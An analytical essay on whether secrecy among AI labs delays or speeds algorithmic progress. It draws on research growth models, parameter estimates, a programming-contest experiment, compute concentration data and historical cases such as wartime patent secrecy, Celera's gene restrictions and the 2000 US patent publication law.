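The result fails if φ equals 1. The growth rate of efficiency is then θ · L^λ, regardless of how much the field already knows. An isolated lab grows at θ · (sL)^λ, which is s^λ times the pooled field's rate. A lab with a third of the inputs would improve at a third of the pooled rate if λ is 1, and at about 58 per cent of it if λ is 0.5. It would never regain the old rate, and its efficiency would keep falling further behind the level it would have reached in a pooled field.

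The historical rate of algorithmic progress is some evidence against this case. If φ were 1 and λ above zero, tripling research inputs every year would make progress accelerate every year. Cunningham and colleagues describe the rate as smooth and steady, which fits a φ below 1 better. The evidence is weaker for recent years, because outsiders know little about the compute behind models released since 2024.

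Secrecy could also lower the long-run rate of progress when φ is below 1, by reducing λ. Jones points out that less duplication, which means a higher λ, raises the economy's long-run growth rate. Applied to AI, the formula g = λn/(1−φ) implies that if secrecy reduces λ by 10 per cent, progress is 10 per cent slower for as long as the secrecy lasts.

Secrecy lowers λ if the share of experiments wasted on duplication keeps rising as the field grows. If that share stays constant, the loss works like a fixed cut in inputs and only delays progress. In the earlier example, going from five labs to ten raises the share of repeats from 54 to 75 per cent. But a growing field may also think of more ideas to test, which would reduce the overlap.

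### How far real labs depart from the example

Real labs' shares of research inputs change over time. A lab that falls behind may lose investors and staff, which would reduce its share and lengthen its delay. Some labs also have better researchers and may get more out of the same number of people and chips. The pooled field is unrealistic too, because even in an open field researchers take time to write papers, read them and make the methods work.

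The least realistic assumption is that labs learn nothing from one another. Leaks, staff moves and published research shorten the delay. Jones similarly warns against applying the equation to a single country, since growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not come only from their own researchers' ideas.

Some models of AI progress nevertheless treat a lab in much this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives each firm its own stock of methods, which grows through the firm's own research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the equation to OpenAI's compute. This shortcut can work for forecasting if the ideas a lab gets from outside grow in step with its own research, but it can't show what would happen if those ideas stopped coming.

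### Published estimates of λ and φ

The best software data come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose contributors test proposed changes on a public platform. It compares the number of tests per day with 255 measurements of the engine's efficiency, and estimates λ at 0.39 and φ at about 0.52. The standard error on φ is about 0.07, so a φ of 1 looks very unlikely for chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate more weight than those for other kinds of software because the data are much better.

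Erdil and colleagues' estimates for AI itself are far less certain. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of people who had written papers on the subject. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 0.8 for φ and from 0.3 to 6 for λ. Their starting assumptions also ruled out a φ of 1 or more, so these estimates aren't evidence against a permanent slowdown.

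Other researchers have had to choose values for their models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 for AI software and a value equivalent to a φ of 0.68. The parameter behind that φ is uncertain by around a factor of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses much less favourable values for technology in the whole economy.

| Field | λ | φ | Source |
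|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.39 | 0.52 | Erdil and colleagues, estimated |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | about 0 | Erdil and colleagues, very uncertain |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | about 0 | Erdil and colleagues, very uncertain |
| AI software | 0.4 | 0.68 | *GATE*, default values |
| Density of computer chips | 1 (assumed) | 0.8 | Jones, from earlier research |
| Whole economy | 0.75 (assumed) | −1.4 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |

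All these values of φ are below 1, which favours a delay over a permanent slowdown. But λ and φ are hard to estimate separately. When inputs and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/(1−φ). Erdil and colleagues found that inputs and productivity in the American economy were so closely correlated that 67 years of data provided only about as much information for telling the two parameters apart as three independent observations would.

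Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the ratio. They put it at about 1 for AI, because they take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year. At that ratio, an isolated lab with a third of the pooled field's inputs would need three times as much compute as the field to get the same result. Their estimate may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that estimates from a period of rapid compute growth may credit software research with gains that came from compute.

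*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that the usual measures of research inputs miss ideas that flow into labs from universities and other fields. Secrecy could reduce these flows, so its effect is hard to judge from those measures. Stockfish can't be used to study this effect because its contributors can see one another's tests. Nobody appears to have compared λ in an open and a closed version of the same AI field, so the closest substitute is evidence from other fields, such as studies of patents and wartime secrecy.

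## Could closed labs advance faster than an open field?

The delay estimates from the growth equation assume that secrecy doesn't change total research inputs. If secrecy led companies to spend more on research, or to spend the same money better, closed labs could advance faster than an open field despite duplicating each other's work.

The same equation gives the increase in research inputs that secrecy would have to bring about to make up for the loss of sharing. In the long run, a lab that learns nothing from others is as efficient as a pooled field with the same total inputs. With three equal labs, secrecy would therefore have to triple the field's total inputs to make each lab as efficient as it would have been under sharing. With five equal labs, total inputs would have to rise fivefold. But if one lab has 80 per cent of the inputs, a 25 per cent increase in the total is enough for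 that lab. These thresholds are lower if labs still learn from each other through leaks and staff moves.

### Paying for discoveries

A lab that publishes a discovery pays the whole cost of it but shares the benefit with its rivals, so it has reason to fund less research and to wait for other labs to pay for risky experiments.

Suppose a research programme would cost a lab $150 million, and the resulting method would earn it an extra $20 million a month until a rival has it. If secrecy protects the method for a year, the lab earns $240 million and the programme is worth funding. If publication lets rivals catch up in four months, the lab earns only $80 million, so it never starts the programme. In this case the method is developed only if the lab can keep it secret, and other labs may still eventually learn it.

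The lab in this example breaks even if it stays ahead for seven and a half months, so it matters how long a lead lasts after publication. Rivals can learn what to build from a paper, but they still need the chips, data and engineers to build it. DeepMind finished training Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, even though that paper described the model's design and training in detail. A lead of that length would cover the cost of some research programmes but not the most expensive ones.

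Large labs also profit from better methods even when they don't keep them secret. A lab that plans to spend $3 billion on training and finds a method with a 1.2x multiplier can train the same models for $2.5 billion, whether or not anyone else uses the method. A lab with a $30 million budget would save only $5 million. Competition would reduce this gain, since rivals with the same savings can cut their prices. Even so, the more compute a lab has, the more research it can justify by its own savings.

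Google and OpenAI both invested heavily while they were still publishing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. OpenAI adopted a profit-making structure that same year, before it published the GPT-3 paper, so it could spend more on compute and staff.

Google funded language research and published it, but it earned its money from advertising and had little to lose from sharing that research until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, Google had restricted publication. Companies may be willing to fund open research only while rivals can't do them much harm with it. Spending has risen enormously since the labs became secretive, but this doesn't show that secrecy caused the increase, because ChatGPT's success gave them reason both to spend more and to publish less.

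### Keeping approaches apart

Researchers who can see one another's early results may all follow whichever approach is ahead. Suppose five labs can each pursue one of two approaches. The first brings quick gains and then levels off, while the second starts slowly but ends up better. If each lab picks at random and sticks to its choice, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one develops the second approach. If the labs publish as they go and all switch to the approach with the best early scores, none develops the second.

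Something like this may have happened with language models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the rule called for too little text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the correction made training about 3.7x more efficient at 2023 compute budgets. That figure assumes developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models. If they had, the published mistake made much of the field less efficient for about two years.

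But publication also allowed DeepMind to correct the mistake for everyone, and later researchers found that the first study went wrong partly because its models were too small. In a secretive field, some labs might have avoided the error, but any lab that made it would have had to discover it alone.

The best direct test of the argument is a programming contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs software competitions. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem of writing a program to identify the gene segments that make up a large number of genetic sequences. An automatic system scored each submission on accuracy and speed.

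Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants into three groups of equal size and similar skill, and gave each group two weeks. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, everyone could read every submission as soon as its author sent it in. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. All three groups could see the current scores and rankings.

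To measure variety, three experts read all 654 submissions and recorded which of ten basic techniques each one used. Every distinct combination of techniques counted as one approach.

| Result | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
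| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The closed group's results fit both the incentive argument and the variety argument. More of its members took part, and those who did averaged 6.9 submissions, compared with 3.9 in the open group. They reported working an average of 14.1 hours, compared with 10.0 in the open group, though only 60 per cent answered that question. Yet the open group produced by far the best program. Nearly all of its active members read other people's code, and their scores rose together as they built on the leading solutions.

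The closed group made more than three times as many submissions as the open group but tried only 1.4 times as many approaches, so most of its extra submissions reused approaches it had already tried. The mixed group tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and had a better top score. A delay before publication might therefore preserve most of the variety while still letting people build on one another's work. But only one group worked under each set of rules, so chance could explain some of these differences.

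The prize rules may also explain part of the open group's drop in effort. Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. The closed group's money all went to the five best solutions, with $500 for first place. In the open group, first place paid $250, because half of the money was reserved for people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. A different split might have kept more of the open group's members involved.

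Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open groups generally do better. They suggest that early sharing suits problems where the best approach is already well known and wide experimentation is less useful. On other problems, they worry, early sharing could lock people into a mediocre approach. AI research probably includes both kinds. Researchers trying to speed up a known calculation may already know roughly how to do it, while those looking for a better model design may need to try many, including some that look poor until someone trains a large version.

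The contest also differed from competition between AI labs, so its results are hard to apply directly. Participants could test an idea at almost no cost, whereas a lab may have to spend millions of dollars, which makes duplicated work more harmful. The open group also shared complete working code immediately, which AI companies never did routinely, even in their most open years. The contest therefore shows that early sharing can reduce variety, but not how much variety secrecy adds among AI labs.

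Variety also depends on how many separate groups are searching. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani's *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type* used data from other TopCoder contests and found that adding competitors often reduced each one's incentive to try but broadened the overall search. If three companies run nearly all the large experiments, secrecy can keep at most three searches independent, apart from differences between teams within each company. Secrecy also leaves university researchers working from older recipes, so their ideas add less to the search than they could. The argument for variety therefore conflicts with the argument for putting most of the compute and researchers in a few labs.

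### Putting compute and researchers in one place

Publishing lets labs share results but not compute. Suppose ten labs can each use 10²³ FLOP on a single test, and a new method shows its value only in runs above 5 × 10²³ FLOP. None of the ten can find out whether the method works, however freely they publish. One lab with all of their compute could run the test using about half of it. Epoch AI has similarly argued that labs with little compute cannot out-innovate competitors with more.

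Companies had gathered most of the necessary resources by the early 2020s. They built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The share of AI PhD graduates from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. In image recognition, the average company model of 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one.

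*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason why large labs might benefit more than small ones from the same discoveries. The team, mostly at MIT, started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which discoveries had produced that gain.

First they changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for adjusting weights or the way the model represents word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. Most changes made less than a 2x difference in compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made a 7.9x difference at this small scale.

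Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x, more than the combined gain, so the improvements overlapped. This slightly weakens the case against secrecy. If one lab has a secret method worth 3x and another has one worth 2x, using both may give less than 6x, so the labs lose less by not sharing.

The team then trained each design at several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. A modern transformer and one without most of the later improvements got better at nearly the same rate as compute increased, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size tested. The LSTM got better more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

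Extending these trends to a typical large training budget in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. The main sources were:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Chinchilla's new balance of model size and text | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | Apparently not |

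The first two account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. For a developer limited to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20x, less than the improvement in computer hardware over a similar period. Small labs could read the same published papers, but labs that could afford large runs gained far more from them.

Small labs may also fail to recognise a major discovery, because a test that uses little compute may not reveal its value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods even make small models worse while making large ones better.

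These findings also suggest that some measured progress comes from buying more chips rather than from new discoveries. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a lab that simply trains a larger transformer each year will appear to become more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Compute budgets for notable models have been growing about fourfold a year. Secrecy can't slow this kind of gain, because every lab already has the transformer and needs only more chips to benefit further.

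However, the extrapolation is long, since GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could shrink the gap. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference between the designs were 25 per cent smaller or larger. But the experiments didn't test changes in training data, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of how labs improve their models. The analysis therefore can't show whether the methods labs now keep secret depend on scale in the same way.

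### How much compute an invention takes

A method can take little compute to invent even if its full value appears only in a large training run. To measure how much compute inventions need, Barnett traced each of the 36 innovations he studied to the paper that introduced it. He added up the compute used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods take few calculations to test but require many chips working together.

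| Innovation | What it does | Total compute | Hardware speed, in trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Sets the basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps values inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
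| FlashAttention, 2022 | Performs a central step of the transformer faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 |

These are small amounts by current standards. The experiments in Google's transformer paper took about 1/150,000 of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and Google ran them on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run.

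Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. Capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, chips that labs have widely used to train recent models, would also have blocked about half. A small, well-equipped team could have developed the rest.

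The compute needed for algorithmic innovations is rising quickly, though. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP. Few universities could afford that much compute, but it would still be a small fraction of what the leading labs used for a single model in 2025.

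Barnett's figures leave out much of the compute used to develop new methods. Papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before a success, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. Finding out which of the many published ideas would work in a model as large as LLaMA 3 took further compute, most of which the catalogue doesn't count. It also leaves out the methods of closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may need larger experiments.

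Together, the two papers suggest that small teams can invent many useful methods but only large labs can find out how well those methods work at scale. This gives large labs an advantage over a field in which the same chips are spread across many small teams. But small teams would choose better problems if the large labs published their test results, and keeping those results secret doesn't make the tests any cheaper to run.

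### Concentration without secrecy

A rich corporate lab can have most of the chips and still publish its findings. Google published the transformer, and DeepMind, which Google owned, published the Chinchilla scaling laws. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to these two changes. OpenAI built GPT-3 on the transformer, and Meta and DeepSeek later used it too.

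Companies also built up their share of researchers and large models before the leading labs became secretive. Their share of the largest models rose from 11 to 96 per cent by 2021, two years before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. Secrecy therefore wasn't necessary for this concentration, and it isn't the source of the benefits of large experiments.

Even so, secrecy may have increased concentration since then. A researcher who wants to learn how the best models work now has to join one of the companies that build them. Small developers who can't read about the leaders' methods fall further behind and find it harder to raise money. If concentration speeds up progress, secrecy could indirectly speed it up too, but secrecy would also push out some people who might have had better ideas.

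Whether the leading labs need secrets to stay ahead depends partly on how much of their lead comes from compute. Mertens and colleagues find that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the highest-scoring models in their data. Advantages specific to one developer matter more among smaller models, where some companies get the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others.

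If this is right, a lab with far more chips than its rivals could publish many of its methods and stay in front, but it might lose its advantage in small, cheap models. But the estimate assumes that a better method gives the same multiplier at every scale. If some methods help large models more, the estimate may attribute to compute some gains that depend on having both the chips and the method. The figures also end in early 2025, so they provide little evidence about more recent methods for training models to reason.

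### Does the revenue depend on secrecy?

Large experiments are expensive, and a lab that published everything might earn too little to pay for them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (submitted 26 October 2026), a document American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, provides evidence on this.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at that pace. Investors have supplied much of its money so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it has raised $141 billion, of which $131 billion remains unspent. Anthropic's ability to buy compute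 thus depends on investors' expectations of its future earnings as well as its current earnings.

Customers seem to pay mainly for new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The newspaper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. In August, open-weight models handled over half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of what customers spent there. Many customers were evidently willing to pay more even though cheaper models weren't far behind.

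Secrecy is only one possible explanation for that willingness. Customers may want the best model available, which could be the best because the lab had more compute. They may also find it inconvenient to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, argues that a lead on test scores loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching stays difficult for longer because companies build Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems. PitchBook gives no evidence that separates the effect of this difficulty from that of model quality.

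A lab could also publish its methods without giving away its models. Competitors would still have to train their own, and by the time they finished, the lab might have released a better one. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first six months on sale, the lab could protect that revenue by waiting six months to publish how it built the model.

Waiting six months to publish a method might protect sales of a lab's current model, but it could still help rivals match the next one. A method usually stays useful for longer than any single model, and a lab may build several generations on the same data recipe or training technique. How much revenue a lab loses by publishing depends on how soon competitors would have learned the method anyway.

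## What happened in other fields when knowledge was withheld or released?

Wars and changes in the law have sometimes cut one group of researchers off from new knowledge, or given it to them sooner, while changing little for another group. Economists treat such events as natural experiments. They compare the gap between the two groups before and after the event, and attribute any change in it to the change in access.

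### Scientists on opposite sides of a war

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took around 100. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, collected these figures from the stamps librarians put on each issue. After the war, scientists in the Allied countries also boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners and kept them out of most international conferences. The boycott did not officially end until 1926.

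Iaria and colleagues studied papers from 160 leading journals and found that citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to work from the author's own country. Researchers probably had not seen the new work. If they had known about it and refused to cite it, they would have had the same reason to stop citing the enemy's pre-war papers, but citations to those did not fall disproportionately.

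To measure the effect on output, the team compared fields that had relied on foreign research to different degrees. American biochemists had relied on top research from the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914, biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent compared with biologists'. Scientists in the more exposed fields also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

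Losing access to the best research did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers, ranked by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than their colleagues. This matters for AI because leading labs withhold details of their best models but still publish much other research.

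The world war disrupted science in many other ways, which is an obvious weakness of this evidence. Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes specific to each camp and each field, left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work, and used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether the exposed fields had lost more people. The result held in all these checks. But the scientists lost conferences and personal contact as well as journals, so the 30 per cent figure reflects much more than the effect of delayed papers. AI researchers at rival labs can still meet at conferences and read whatever the other labs publish.

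### Inventions that the US government sealed

During the Second World War, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national defence. People who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reports about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 applications. In the most affected areas, such as radar and cryptography, the office ordered secrecy for more than half of all applications at the peak. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

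Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, and these went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would therefore make secrecy look beneficial, so Gross instead uses differences in how long the secrecy lasted. A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications filed in 1940, but made no clear difference for those filed in 1945.

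Gross compared secret patents from 1945 with those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, the 1945 patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation, after allowing for changes among comparable patents. Gross found no such effect for firms inside the programme, or for all firms together. Firms in the programme could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may be why longer secrecy did not measurably reduce later citations of their patents.

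The gap appears in patents filed three to four years after the secret one, then fades. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than ideas that everyone forgot. A temporary loss fits the growth equation's prediction that secrecy usually delays progress without permanently lowering its rate. The support is weak, though, because citations to particular inventions could recover even if the field as a whole never caught up.

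Secrecy orders also led some firms to stop working on a technology. Small firms, and those without government research contracts, became less likely to patent in areas where officials had sealed a large share of their applications, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. This result is weak evidence about AI, since AI labs choose secrecy because it helps them make money, whereas a secrecy order stopped a firm from patenting its invention and could stop it from selling it. For example, Gross found almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company.

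American patents began listing citations only in 1947, so Gross's study misses follow-on work in patents granted before then. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that secrecy had a limited effect on total invention, but Gross had no clean comparison group to test this.

### Genes that companies needed a licence to use

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990 and put its results in the public domain. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. It released an incomplete draft in 2001. Celera sold access to its data and required other companies to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery based on a gene that the public project had not yet sequenced. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, a process completed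 in 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had held, about 6 per cent of all known genes. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

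To test whether Celera's genes were simply less promising, Williams looked at whether research on a gene increased once it entered the public domain, and whether genes Celera held for longer did worse than genes it held only briefly. Across her tests, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The effect lasted for years, even though everyone knew the restrictions would end by 2003.

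Anyone could view Celera's gene data on its website or order it on a free disc, so the study measures the effect of legal and commercial restrictions rather than secrecy. A closed AI lab's rivals can neither read its method nor buy a licence to it, so one might expect a larger loss. But a rival that works out the method for itself can usually use it freely, whereas Celera's terms covered anything a company developed from its data.

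Williams takes Celera's existence as given, but the company may have entered only because it hoped to earn money from genes. The incentive argument for secrecy likewise holds that people do more research when they can profit from keeping the results exclusive. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date forward to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers gave Celera the credit. If they were right, the restrictions reduced work on some genes, while the race for genes led to the whole genome being finished sooner. A comparison between genes can't show which effect was larger.

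### What changed when patent applications came out sooner

The best evidence on disclosure comes from a change in American patent law. Inventors could once keep an application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the office published them after 18 months, as most other countries already did. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

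Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American patents whose inventors had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European rules did not change, so the European "twin" shows what would have happened to each invention without the new American law. The law sped up disclosure by about two years according to this working paper, and by about a year and a half according to the version published in 2023.

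| Outcome | Change after earlier publication |
|---|---|
| Citations from later patents within ten years | 14.7% more |
| Time from application to the first few citations | 25–29% less |
| Overlap with the most similar later patents | 2.1% less |
| Overlap with moderately similar later patents | 12% more |
| Applications that inventors abandoned | Up to 5.2% fewer |
| Research spending, at firms whose patents came out about 16 months sooner than at less affected firms | 4% more |

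The abandonment figure comes from a before-and-after comparison of American applications, without twins, so it is less reliable than the citation results. Hegde and colleagues count waiting time from the date of application, so part of the drop in waiting time occurred because people could see the patent sooner.

Europe already published these inventions after 18 months, so American inventors could have read about them there. The study therefore measures only the extra effect of publication in the United States, and probably understates the effect of disclosure itself. A comparison with Japan supports this: the new law cut the time to a first citation by 37 per cent for inventions whose twin was in Japanese, and so harder for Americans to read, compared with 20 per cent for those with European twins in the same analysis.

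Patent law protected the firms that published, so the rise in research spending may not contradict the argument that publication weakens incentives where such protection is missing. The new law let inventors claim royalties from anyone who used a published invention before the patent office granted the patent. An AI lab that publishes a training method usually has no comparable protection, so it can't count on the same benefit.

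Congress hoped the law would reduce duplicated research. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested this with records of rejected patent claims. When a patent examiner rejects a claim as obvious or not new, the examiner names the earlier patent that blocks it. If people learn about an invention sooner, fewer should try to patent the same thing.

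The team compared patents filed just before the law took effect with patents filed just after it, and made two more comparisons using other methods. Earlier disclosure reduced duplicated claims in later applications by 2.9 to 14.3 per cent. American rejection records were available only from 2008, years after the change, but European records go back to 1977 and also showed a decline.

This is the closest we have to a direct measurement of how much duplication disclosure prevents, and the effect is modest. It may overstate how much research was saved, because a lawyer who reads a rival's application can reword a claim after the inventor has already done the work. Lück and colleagues also found fewer abandoned applications, so the change probably went beyond rewording. Immediate sharing might prevent more duplication than publication after 18 months.

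### Did openness narrow the search?

In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, people who could read one another's code tried fewer approaches. Evidence from research with genetically engineered mice, which are used to study disease, suggests that openness can also lead scientists to try more approaches.

DuPont held rights over certain types of engineered mice, which made them costly for academics to use. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made access cheaper. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compares later research that used the affected mice with research that used others. Williams, citing a 2008 draft, reports that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent relative to papers on the others. A 2009 draft by Murray and colleagues attributes the increase in follow-on research to a substantial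 rise in exploration of more diverse research paths. The published version adds that new researchers entered the field, and that cheaper access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

The contest and the mouse study probably had different results because people shared different kinds of things. The contestants all worked on one problem with a public ranking, so the leading program was the obvious one to copy. Laboratories can use a mouse to study many different questions, and cheaper access let in people with questions of their own. An AI lab that published its data-filtering methods might attract a similar range of newcomers, while one that published a recipe for a high score on a popular test might mostly attract imitators.

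The mouse study has the same limitation as the Celera study. Scientists had already described the mice in published papers, so the agreements made access cheaper but did not reveal a secret.

Other evidence on variety is mixed. After the American patent law changed, moderately similar patents overlapped more, and patents drew on a narrower range of earlier technologies. Hegde and colleagues suggest that inventors were taking smaller steps from work they could now see sooner. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, which suggests that isolation made research more varied worldwide. But the scientists who had depended most on the other camp also produced less important work, so the extra variety did not make up for what they lost.

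### An idea that two groups found separately

Researchers can also rediscover what others have kept secret. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all of it secret until 1997.

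Researchers in America, who knew nothing of this work, soon had the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general principle in 1976, along with essentially Williamson's method. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with essentially Cocks's method. The public field was therefore six years behind GCHQ on the principle, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's.

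One such case is weak evidence of how often rediscovery happens. People know about this one because outsiders published the idea and GCHQ later opened its files. If outsiders had never thought of it, GCHQ might still be keeping it secret, and nobody could count it among the secrets the field failed to rediscover. Some secrets do last much longer, such as two cryptographic patent applications from the Second World War era that Gross says stayed secret until 2000.

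Public-key cryptography was also a good candidate for rediscovery because it took mathematical insight but no expensive experiments, and the growth of computer networks gave people outside government a reason to want it. An AI method that someone can work out on paper and test on a small model may be as easy to rediscover, but only someone who can pay for a very large training run can rediscover a finding that shows up only at that scale.

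### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of the estimated losses fall between about 10 and 30 per cent, but they measure different outcomes, including papers, citations and diagnostic tests, and none measures the rate of progress. If the field lost a quarter of its effective research inputs, the growth equation implies that it would be about three months behind if inputs were tripling every year, or about 19 months behind if they were growing by 20 per cent a year.

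Restrictions may reduce a field's total output by less than the gap between restricted and open topics suggests. Suppose that without restrictions, researchers would publish 100 papers on each of two sets of genes, and that one set is then restricted. If the restrictions prevent 25 papers from being written, the restricted set has 25 per cent fewer papers than the open one, and total output falls by 12.5 per cent. If the researchers write those 25 papers about open genes instead, the restricted set has 75 papers and the open set has 125. The gap grows to 40 per cent, but total output doesn't change. AI researchers who can't build on a secret method will also work on something else, so comparisons between restricted and open work may exaggerate the effect of secrecy on total progress.

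Celera's restrictions lasted at most two years, and the longest-lasting wartime orders typically delayed a patent by two or three years. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is much shorter, which suggests less harm, but AI methods improve quickly. If efficiency triples every year, researchers using six-month-old knowledge are behind by a factor of about 1.7. In a field that improves by 5 per cent a year, they would be behind by less than 3 per cent. Some AI secrets, such as the details missing from the GPT-4 report, also have no end date, and no government order will release them all on one day, as happened in 1945. For these secrets, the historical estimates of harm are more likely to be too low.

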